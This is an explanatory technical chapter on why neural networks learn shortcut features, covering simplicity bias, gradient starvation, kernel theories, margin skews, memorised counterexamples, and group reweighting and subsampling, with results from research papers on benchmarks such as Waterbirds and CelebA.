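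An audit can show that a trained model could use a feature, but not that it does. The dog classifier showed no sign of relying on the ticking clock, even though every training recording of a dog contained it. A high score also doesn't mean that an attribute is spurious. For example, a patient's age may be visible in an X-ray and predict a disease, and a doctor would still want to take it into account.

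Audits that test recorded attributes can also miss a shortcut if no one recorded the relevant attribute. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards, and the hospital's system stored those scanners' images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the X-rays by hand, after their network had learned to tell the departments apart.

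## Why do networks learn the easier feature first?

A dataset usually contains several features that predict the label, and an audit cannot reveal which of them a network will learn. That depends partly on how the network is trained. Training starts from small random weights. The computer calculates a loss, which is high when the network's scores don't match the labels, and then the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss fastest. It changes all the weights slightly in that direction and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

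Networks trained this way tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, and sometimes never learn the complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, but they disagree about what makes a pattern simple.

### Straight and jagged boundaries

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. For example, a nearly straight boundary based on colour can separate white swans from all bears except polar bears. A rule based on shape could be almost perfect, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

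In one artificial dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. The first number is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates them. For each of the other 49, positive and negative examples occupy five alternating bands, which take four thresholds to separate.

To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers replaced some of them with values from other, randomly chosen examples. Replacing the first number reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while replacing all 49 others did not change it. The result was the same with 249 banded features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the banded ones, so the networks had enough data and capacity to learn them.

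The researchers then built a version from real images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class showed a zero above a car, and every image in the other showed a one above a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. All four relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

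In these datasets, the simple feature was at least as predictive as the others. In another dataset, it was right for only 95% of examples, while every banded feature was right for all of them. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature alone and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set, even after a search for the best training settings. Without the simple feature, the networks reached 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy on P itself, not only after a distribution shift.

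Shah and colleagues also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on a simpler dataset with one straight feature and one three-banded feature. If the input has *d* numbers, the network's weights on the straight feature end up roughly √*d* times as large as those on the banded one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later gave a more general definition of the bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

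The researchers only conjecture that the same happens in natural data, where features are rarely so cleanly separated. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find networks that do use the CIFAR half of the same images, so networks don't have to ignore the photographs.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature can also be easy to learn because it is large. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two together.

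The researchers generated examples from two hidden values, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They multiplied each value by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 input numbers, and added the results. Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, so it does not change how much the best possible classifier relies on that feature. The best classifier also makes some use of the shortcut, so they defined shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1, as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

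When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for instance when it was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. This bias toward the amplified feature was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but adding a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to create it. The most common such unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged.

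Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer. According to the formula, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger *a* × μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature is amplified more than 1.24 times as much as the other. The formula rests on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and the bias could be very small near that threshold.

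To test the idea in pictures, the researchers drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label, and made the circle larger. An image network relied more on the circle even when the square was more predictive. They then trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the bird's appearance was 99% predictive, and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on those birds, so a background may become a shortcut partly because it fills so much of the picture.

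### Several equally good cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test from neuroscience, in which people have to work out which property of a card determines the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. For example, one class might contain only small red squares and another only large blue ellipses. They then tested the networks on all other combinations, where the four cues predicted different labels.

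The researchers compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches. All three relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored close to 100% when colour counted as the right answer, and about 33% for every other cue, which is chance level with three classes. ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers left out colour, the networks relied on size instead. The ranking was similar across ten random starting points.

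To explain why networks learn the easier feature first, researchers measured how small a version of ResNet20 could be and still learn each cue's labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order matches the networks' preferences. The proposed reason is that a rule that needs few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so many more settings of the weights produce it, and training is more likely to end at one of them. The researchers supported this by training a network to use orientation, disturbing its weights, and retraining it on the pictures in which all the cues agreed. With larger disturbances, the network increasingly switched to colour. The ranking by this measure was not quite the same, though, because shape came ahead of size.

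A similar experiment with photographs of faces shows why this matters for fairness. When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, networks tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using a cue the researchers had not labelled.

### Other meanings of "simple"

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes two more definitions of "easier". The first concerns the statistics of the data. Networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later relations among three or more values. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds a similar order in models that generate images by removing noise. The second concerns the learned function. Networks learn functions that change slowly across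 the input space before those that change rapidly, a tendency known as spectral bias.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* raises the possibility that networks learn simple features first because they learn the most frequent patterns first, and frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be simple.

Simplicity bias is also a circular explanation if "simple" just means whatever a network learns first. Measuring simplicity by counting boundary pieces avoids this because the count does not depend on the network. Counting parameters mostly avoids it too, although the figures above depend on using ResNet20. Colour may be easy for a convolutional network to learn for reasons that would not apply to every learner.

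Shortcuts also don't have to be simple, as the location rule for stars and moons showed. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are usually simple, and simplicity bias leads to shortcuts only when that hypothesis holds.

### Gradient starvation

Learning the easy feature first does harm mainly when the network then fails to learn the other one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can happen.

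For a task with two labels, training usually minimises the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. Let *m* be the network's score for an example, positive if it favours the correct label. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's influence on the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 when *m* is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2, and about 0.018 when it is 4.

Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label, and colour is easier to learn.

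1. At the start, all scores are near zero, so every example has a factor of about 0.5.
2. The weights that respond to colour grow fastest, because changing them reduces the loss most.
3. Colour alone soon gives most examples a high score. At a score of 4, an example has about 1/28 of its original influence.
4. The weights that respond to shape learn from the same examples, so their gradient has shrunk by the same factor. They hardly change from then on, even though shape still predicts the label.

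The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues use a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified, linearised network when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

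They illustrated the effect with two groups of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then moved the groups slightly apart, so that the horizontal position alone was just enough to separate them. The network now learned an almost straight boundary and ignored the vertical position, even though the boundary passed very close to some points. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this. Adding a penalty on large scores, which keeps the loss from becoming so small, restored the curved boundary and so supported the proposed mechanism.

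Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence because colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data. Colour matched the label on 90% of the images in one part of that data and 80% in the other, while the digit's shape could match it on at most 75%.

The paper also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could fit the book perfectly by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is close to zero, so little gradient remains for learning chess, even though the book contains enough information to teach the game.

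### A proof for one task

Arguments about gradient starvation usually rely on linearised networks, but in June 2026 Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analysed the whole training run of an ordinary non-linear network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input in their task is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The remaining numbers are noise. The intended rule is always right, so it is more accurate on P than the shortcut.

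The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns from a fresh batch of examples at every step. Training goes through three phases:

- **Alignment (Ia):** Within a very short time, each unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. After that, the two reinforce each other.
- **Rapid growth (Ib):** The weights on the third number grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule could grow at a similar rate, but they start far behind, because a unit gets almost no useful gradient from the first two numbers until it already responds to their combination. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always the third number.
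- **Suppression (II):** This phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have high scores, so their gradients are small and the shortcut grows more slowly. The gradient for the XOR rule shrinks too, and the rule remains almost unlearned.

The theorem is that as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and zero on minority examples, with probability approaching 1. This happens even with enough training examples for the same kind of network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

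The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/ln(*d*), so counterexamples must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. Only the last phase needs this condition. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut faster even if λ stays constant.

The network's later behaviour with a constant λ is less certain. In simulations with 100 input numbers and a large enough λ, the shortcut's weights grew, overshot and then declined. Around step 500, several units began to learn the XOR rule. Some units ended up specialising in the rule and others in the shortcut, which the network never fully lost. It eventually classified both groups correctly.

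LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified version with a single unit. The shortcut stops growing when the size of the score reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). At that point, the weak pull from each of the many majority examples adds up to balance the strong pull from each of the few minority examples. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) times that value. The table shows how long the XOR weight takes to catch up with the shortcut if it starts at 0.01. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

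| Minority share (λ) | Score at balance | Growth rate of XOR weight | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 |

In this simplified model, the network always learns the intended rule eventually, but when counterexamples are rare, this can take so long that training ends first. The result is preliminary because the model leaves out interactions between units and some of the effect of the growing XOR weight. It is better established that networks learn the shortcut faster at first, and some methods for reducing shortcuts depend on this.

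### Kernel accounts

Another group of theories uses the neural tangent kernel to describe training. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, so researchers can calculate how learning proceeds. They break the labels down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network has learned only 37% of the second pattern by the time it has learned 99% of the first.

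Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to data that form clusters, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. They proved that in linear networks, patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The network therefore learns the majority groups' patterns first.

They also found that these patterns can still dominate after training. Suppose there are two large clusters, each with 47.5% of the examples, and two small ones, each with 2.5%. Their centres are all at a distance of 1 from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other. If the variance within each cluster is 0.1, their formula gives a weight of 0.83 to the direction of each large cluster and 0.20 to that of each small one. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore depends on how much the examples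 within a cluster vary.

This result and the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models are nearly unbiased can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Hermann and colleagues' theorem assumed very little variance within each class, and their experiments changed how strongly a feature was amplified rather than how many examples contained it.

The kernel account also shows that gradient starvation cannot be the only cause of shortcuts. Lim and colleagues used squared error instead of the logistic loss. With this loss and a fixed kernel, the network learns each pattern independently, so learning one cannot shrink the gradient for another, yet the network still learns the shortcut first. They also found that shortcuts can persist when training limits the margin, so networks' tendency to maximise margins is not a complete explanation either.

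The theory was tested on a realistic network, ResNet-18, by measuring how closely different sets of labels matched the leading patterns of the network's kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels given by a shortcut matched more closely than the true labels. But a real network's kernel changes during training, so the mathematical results apply to real networks only approximately.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same framework to derive a condition under which a network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed the core feature's strength. When α is 95%, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

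### Batch size and the choice of optimiser

In the kernel accounts, the data and the architecture largely determine which feature comes first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that random variation during training matters too. They treat each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. The game has two stable outcomes, in which the examples either all push towards the core feature or all push towards the shortcut.

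One study concludes that training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. In its experiments with coloured digits, networks learned the colour quickly and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased that reliance.

The XOR theorem proves that SGD learns the shortcut, which may seem to show the opposite, but it requires very large batches, which keep the random variation small. The simulations used batches of 5,000 for inputs of only 100 numbers. The theorem also does not assume, as Li and colleagues do, that the network contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

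The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects the simplicity bias. Muon, a recent alternative to SGD, learns different features at more equal rates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the two on handwritten digits with an added pixel that reveals the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, which made the digit the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A weaker simplicity bias therefore helps only if the dominant feature is the wrong one.

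### Is simplicity bias a fault?

However, networks may need this bias. A preference for simple rules is a leading explanation for why networks that can fit random labels still do well on new examples. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks prefer colour because simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, an argument others had already used to explain why networks generalise. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starvation can prevent overfitting, because it stops the network from learning weaker features that may be noise.

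Removing the bias altogether would probably make networks worse, as the objection says. But the bias helps only to the extent that the simple rule is also the right one, and a rule's simplicity is no evidence that it will still work under a different distribution Q. Even on P, the bias can be too strong, as shown by the networks that relied on a 95% accurate feature when perfect ones were available.

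Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off in terms of message length. The labels of a dataset can be sent as a rule followed by a list of corrections. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but may need fewer corrections. For example, a shortcut might take 100 bits and be wrong on 5% of examples, while the intended rule takes 10,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut then takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter message once there are more than about 35,000 examples. This threshold rises to about 870,000 if the shortcut is wrong on only 0.1% of examples. If the shortcut is never wrong, it gives the shorter message however many examples there are.

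More data can therefore lead a learner away from a simple shortcut, as long as the data contain counterexamples. More data can also do harm when the unreliable feature is the complex one, because a larger sample makes it worth learning. On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the order their theory predicts.

Counterexamples do not remove every harm caused by simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can make a model less accurate for some groups even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's.

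## Why does fitting every training example not correct the shortcut?

Many datasets that contain a shortcut also contain examples that contradict it. The Waterbirds training set has 240 of them, such as waterbirds in forests. A large network can learn to classify all 240 correctly, but it often still misclassifies new images of waterbirds in forests.

Earlier sections gave two partial explanations. The intended feature may be too unreliable to predict the label alone, or it may be more complicated than the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for tasks in which neither explanation applies. In their "easy-to-learn" tasks, the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and deployment. The background takes only two values and, given the label, provides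 no further information about the intended feature.

One such task divides the MNIST digits into two classes of five digits each and adds a number for a background colour. Each image is expanded into enough features for a linear boundary to separate the classes without the colour. When tested on images whose colour always contradicted the label, the boundary with the widest margin was less accurate the more often the colour had matched the label in training.

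It is puzzling that fitting every training example doesn't correct the shortcut, because in the simplest model of the task it does. In this model, two numbers describe each animal, the first for its shape and the second for its background. A cow has the label *y* = +1 and a camel *y* = −1. Animals on their usual background are at *y*(1, 1), so a cow on grass is at (1, 1) and a camel on sand is at (−1, −1). Animals on the wrong background are at *y*(1, −1).

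A linear rule multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The rule with the widest margin uses the weights with the smallest squared length (the sum of their squares) among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Here those weights are (1, 0), so the rule ignores the background, however few animals stand on the wrong one.

### Geometric skew

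Real animals differ in how clearly their shape shows. Suppose the majority examples are still at *y*(1, 1), but the few minority training examples happen to have very clear shapes and are at *y*(3, −1). The table compares two rules that both fit all the training examples.

| Weights (shape, background) | Score of majority | Score of minority | Squared length | Score of a new animal at *y*(1, −1) |
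|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The weights (0.5, 0.5) are the shortest that give the majority a score of 1, so this rule has the widest margin. Its boundary is 1.41 from the nearest training example, compared with 1 for the rule that uses shape alone. A wide margin helps a rule predict well on P, so by that standard the rule that uses the background is better. It still recognises the very clear cows on sand, but a cow on sand whose shape is at 1 gets a score of 0, exactly on the boundary, and the rule would call a slightly less clear cow there a camel.

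The minority examples can be clearer than the majority by chance, because there are fewer of them. If 1% of all animals are hard to see, whatever their background, a majority group of 950 will contain about nine or ten such animals. A minority group of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the training set lacks the one kind of animal that would rule out the tilted boundary.

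Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more digit examples they used, the longer the weights had to be to separate the classes by shape. They suspect this is because larger samples include more of the rare, difficult examples, but they assume the pattern in their theory rather than derive it. The minority has fewer examples, so a rule needs much shorter weights to fit it by shape than to fit everything by shape. They call this gap a geometric skew. Because of it, a rule that uses the background for the majority and a little shape for the minority can fit every example with shorter weights than a rule that uses shape alone.

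Their first theorem relates the skew to the weight on the background. Let *r* be the length of the weights needed to fit the minority by shape, divided by the length needed to fit the whole training set by shape. If the background is always +1 or −1, and we leave out some small correction terms:

1 − 2√*r* ≤ weight on the background ≤ 1/*r* − 1

When the groups are equally hard to fit, *r* is 1 and the upper limit on the background's weight is zero, so the rule ignores the background. When *r* is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. In the calculation above, *r* is 1/3 and the limits are −0.15 and 2, a wide range around the true value of 0.5. The paper describes the bounds as instructive but not numerically tight.

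The theorem covers only linear rules, but the paper uses the same geometry to interpret failures in deep networks, including one with no obvious spurious correlation. In that experiment, most of the cat and dog training photographs were tinted blue and a few green, with no link between tint and label. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test photograph was green. The paper attributes this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

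### Statistical skew

The original example, with minority animals at *y*(1, −1), has no geometric skew, and the widest-margin rule ignores the background. But gradient descent approaches that rule only gradually, and a real training run eventually stops.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of examples. If the weights start at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. This agreement is 1 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background, so the background gets 0.9 times as much weight as shape.

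Later steps reduce this excess, but the gradients shrink as the scores rise. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the example exactly for the exponential loss, which is e to the power of minus the score and behaves much like the logistic loss. Let *p* be the share of examples in which the background matches, and *t* the number of steps times a very small learning rate.

- Shape weight + background weight = ln(1 + 2*pt*)
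- Shape weight − background weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)

The table gives the background weight divided by the shape weight, calculated from these formulas.

| Training time (*t*) | Background matches in 95% | Background matches in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Eventually the ratio falls only as fast as 1/ln *t*, and halving it from 0.24 takes about 460 times as much training. The paper calls this a statistical skew because it depends on the number of examples of each kind, not on where they lie. Its second theorem extends the result to any of the paper's easy-to-learn tasks without a geometric skew.

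In this example, the leftover weight does no harm as long as backgrounds stay as strong as they were in training, because the shape weight is always larger. At *t* = 1,000, the rule would fail on an animal whose background was more than about four times as strong as in training.

Real training data usually contain both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They built a balanced control set from two copies of the same images, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then made a second set by duplicating the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating an image does not move the widest-margin boundary, so any difference between networks trained on the two sets must come from the proportions.

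The experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured line. In both cases, the network trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable to changes in the strength of the spurious feature and in how often it matched the label. The CIFAR-10 version had only about 5,000 distinct pictures, so overall accuracy was low.

### Larger models and memorised counterexamples

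The obvious remedy is to upweight the counterexamples. Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for smaller groups, so that every group contributes equally to the total. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

In their 2020 study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues tested how well this works for models of different sizes. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they fed the output of a fixed, pretrained network into a simpler classifier and varied the number of random features the classifier used, up to 10,000. As the models grew, average error fell, but error on the worst group rose.

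| Worst-group test error | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, minority upweighted | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Large models, minority upweighted | Over 60% | 42.4% or more |
| Models of any size, ordinary training | Over 50% | About 44% |

The small models could not fit every training example, and the one trained on CelebA misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The large models made no training errors but did worst on new images from the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. They had fitted the training examples from these groups using patterns that did not carry over to new images, which the researchers informally call memorising.

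A linear model can memorise examples if each one comes with a long list of random numbers in addition to its shape and background. Two long random lists are almost at right angles to each other, so adding weights along one example's list changes that example's score and hardly affects any other. These weights add to the total squared length, which widest-margin training keeps as small as possible, so training tends to produce a rule that leaves few examples to memorise.

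Suppose that in 1,000 photographs the background points to the wrong animal 50 times and the shape is too unclear 100 times. To fit every photograph, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 50 examples, compared with 100 for a model that relies on shape. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a preference for memorising fewer examples can produce a worst-group error of at least two thirds in a linear model with enough random numbers among its inputs, while the same model without those numbers stays below one quarter. Their proof assumes that the minority makes up at most one example in 2,001.

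Simulations supported the explanation. Larger models did worse on the worst-performing group only when the majority was large enough and the background was informative enough compared with the shape. When all the groups were the same size, larger models did better. However, the explanation assumes that the background is the less noisy feature, and the researchers note that in other cases models might use it because the intended feature is more complex.

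In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model must memorise examples to keep relying on a shortcut when the intended feature is reliable. In their artificial task, the intended feature was a shape, and the background was easier to learn but matched the label in only 90% of examples. Without random numbers to memorise, the model learned the background first, then switched to the shape when it could not otherwise reduce its loss on the remaining examples. With random numbers in the input, it memorised those examples and never switched to the shape. The researchers proved a version of both results for linear models as the sample grows very large. They compare the memorising model to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added epicycles for the planets that did not fit.

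Counterexamples can therefore correct a shortcut if the model has no easier way to fit them. Finding memorised examples inside a real network is harder. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off up to three of the channels (the outputs of individual filters) with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on the minority groups and by at most about 2 on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if the channels helped the network fit particular training images.

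The results of You et al. support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a few channels hold most of what the network has memorised about the minority. The network initially classified 88 of the 184 landbirds on water correctly, and the largest change corresponds to 22 of the 184. The network also had not fitted every example, unlike the large models that Sagawa et al. studied.

### Why extra weight on the minority wears off

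Upweighting fails in large models for a mathematical reason. Once a rule classifies every training example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the rule's scores. For linear rules, gradient descent on the logistic loss then approaches the widest-margin boundary, whether or not some examples have extra weight.

Under the exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by 62 has the same effect as subtracting ln 62, or about 4.1, from its score. That matters a great deal when scores are around 1, but scores keep growing without limit, so subtracting 4.1 affects the direction of the boundary less and less. In the earlier calculation, the rule must give the animals at *y*(3, −1) a score of at least 1. Multiplying their loss doesn't change that requirement, so the shortest weights are still (0.5, 0.5).

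*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) finds that weights work better, even in overparameterised models, with losses that fall more slowly, as a power of the score. It calls these losses polynomially tailed. If the loss is 1 divided by the score, an example with a weight of 62 needs a score 62 times as high as an unweighted example's to have the same weighted loss. This ratio stays the same as the scores grow, so the effect of the weight does not fade.

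Developers can also keep the scores from growing by penalizing large weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty reduced worst-group error in large upweighted models but increased their average error. These models no longer fitted every training example. On CelebA, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error under the strong penalty.

### Discarding most of the data

Sagawa and colleagues also tried subsampling, which means randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

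On CelebA, a large network trained on the images left after subsampling had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with upweighting, had errors of 11.3% and 25.6%. Larger models did better on the worst group with subsampling but worse with upweighting.

Balancing the groups removes the advantage of using the background. The background then agrees with the label exactly half the time, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise half the examples, and the first gradient step would give it no weight. The groups are also equally likely to include unclear animals.

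Classical theory does not predict that discarding data to equalize group sizes will reduce worst-group error. Discarding examples increases the number of rules that fit the rest, so a bound on the worst of those rules can only get looser. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the gain with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The widest-margin boundary depends on the outermost points of each class, and a bigger group has more extreme ones. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.2 on average, while the largest of 50 is about 2.2. That difference pushes the boundary out of place, and making the groups equal in size restores the symmetry.

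Their theory also implies that subsampling should not help when the groups already have nearly the same outermost points. For example, if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest of 1,000 is about 0.999 and the largest of 50 is about 0.98.

Careful tuning narrows the gap between the two methods. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with a form of upweighting that draws examples from small groups more often. Besides the two image datasets, they used MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and used worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set to choose the best model and decide when to stop training.

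| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Small groups drawn more often | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The two balancing methods differ by at most two percentage points on every dataset. This is compatible with the earlier failure of upweighting, because stopping early and penalising large weights both prevent a model from memorising the minority. Idrissi and colleagues still recommend trying subsampling first, since it is faster, less sensitive to the settings and more stable in long training runs. Even ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the original paper on that dataset, so much of the failure seems to depend on how developers train the network. All of these scores rely on validation-set group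 labels, which developers often lack.

Without any group labels, a developer can balance only the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes while training pretrained models for a long time without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the smaller class more weight or sampling it more often improved worst-group accuracy at first, but that accuracy then collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfitted the few minority examples in the smaller class.

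Discarding data avoided the collapse but hurt performance on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class there, and cutting them to match the number of waterbirds reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. CelebA's rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so the method keeps all of them. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding only part of the larger class and drawing more often from the smaller one.

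These experiments also qualify the finding that larger models do worse, which concerned upweighted models. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, a larger model rarely lowers worst-group accuracy and sometimes raises it, especially if the model is pretrained. It found such gains on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. When the classes were suitably balanced, greater size generally improved worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example. With no balancing or an unsuitable kind, greater size made no difference or lowered accuracy.

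### Is the loss function at fault?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that even a model with fewer parameters than training examples can learn the shortcut, so memorising is not the whole problem. They attribute the shortcut to the preference for wide margins that comes with cross-entropy, the usual loss.

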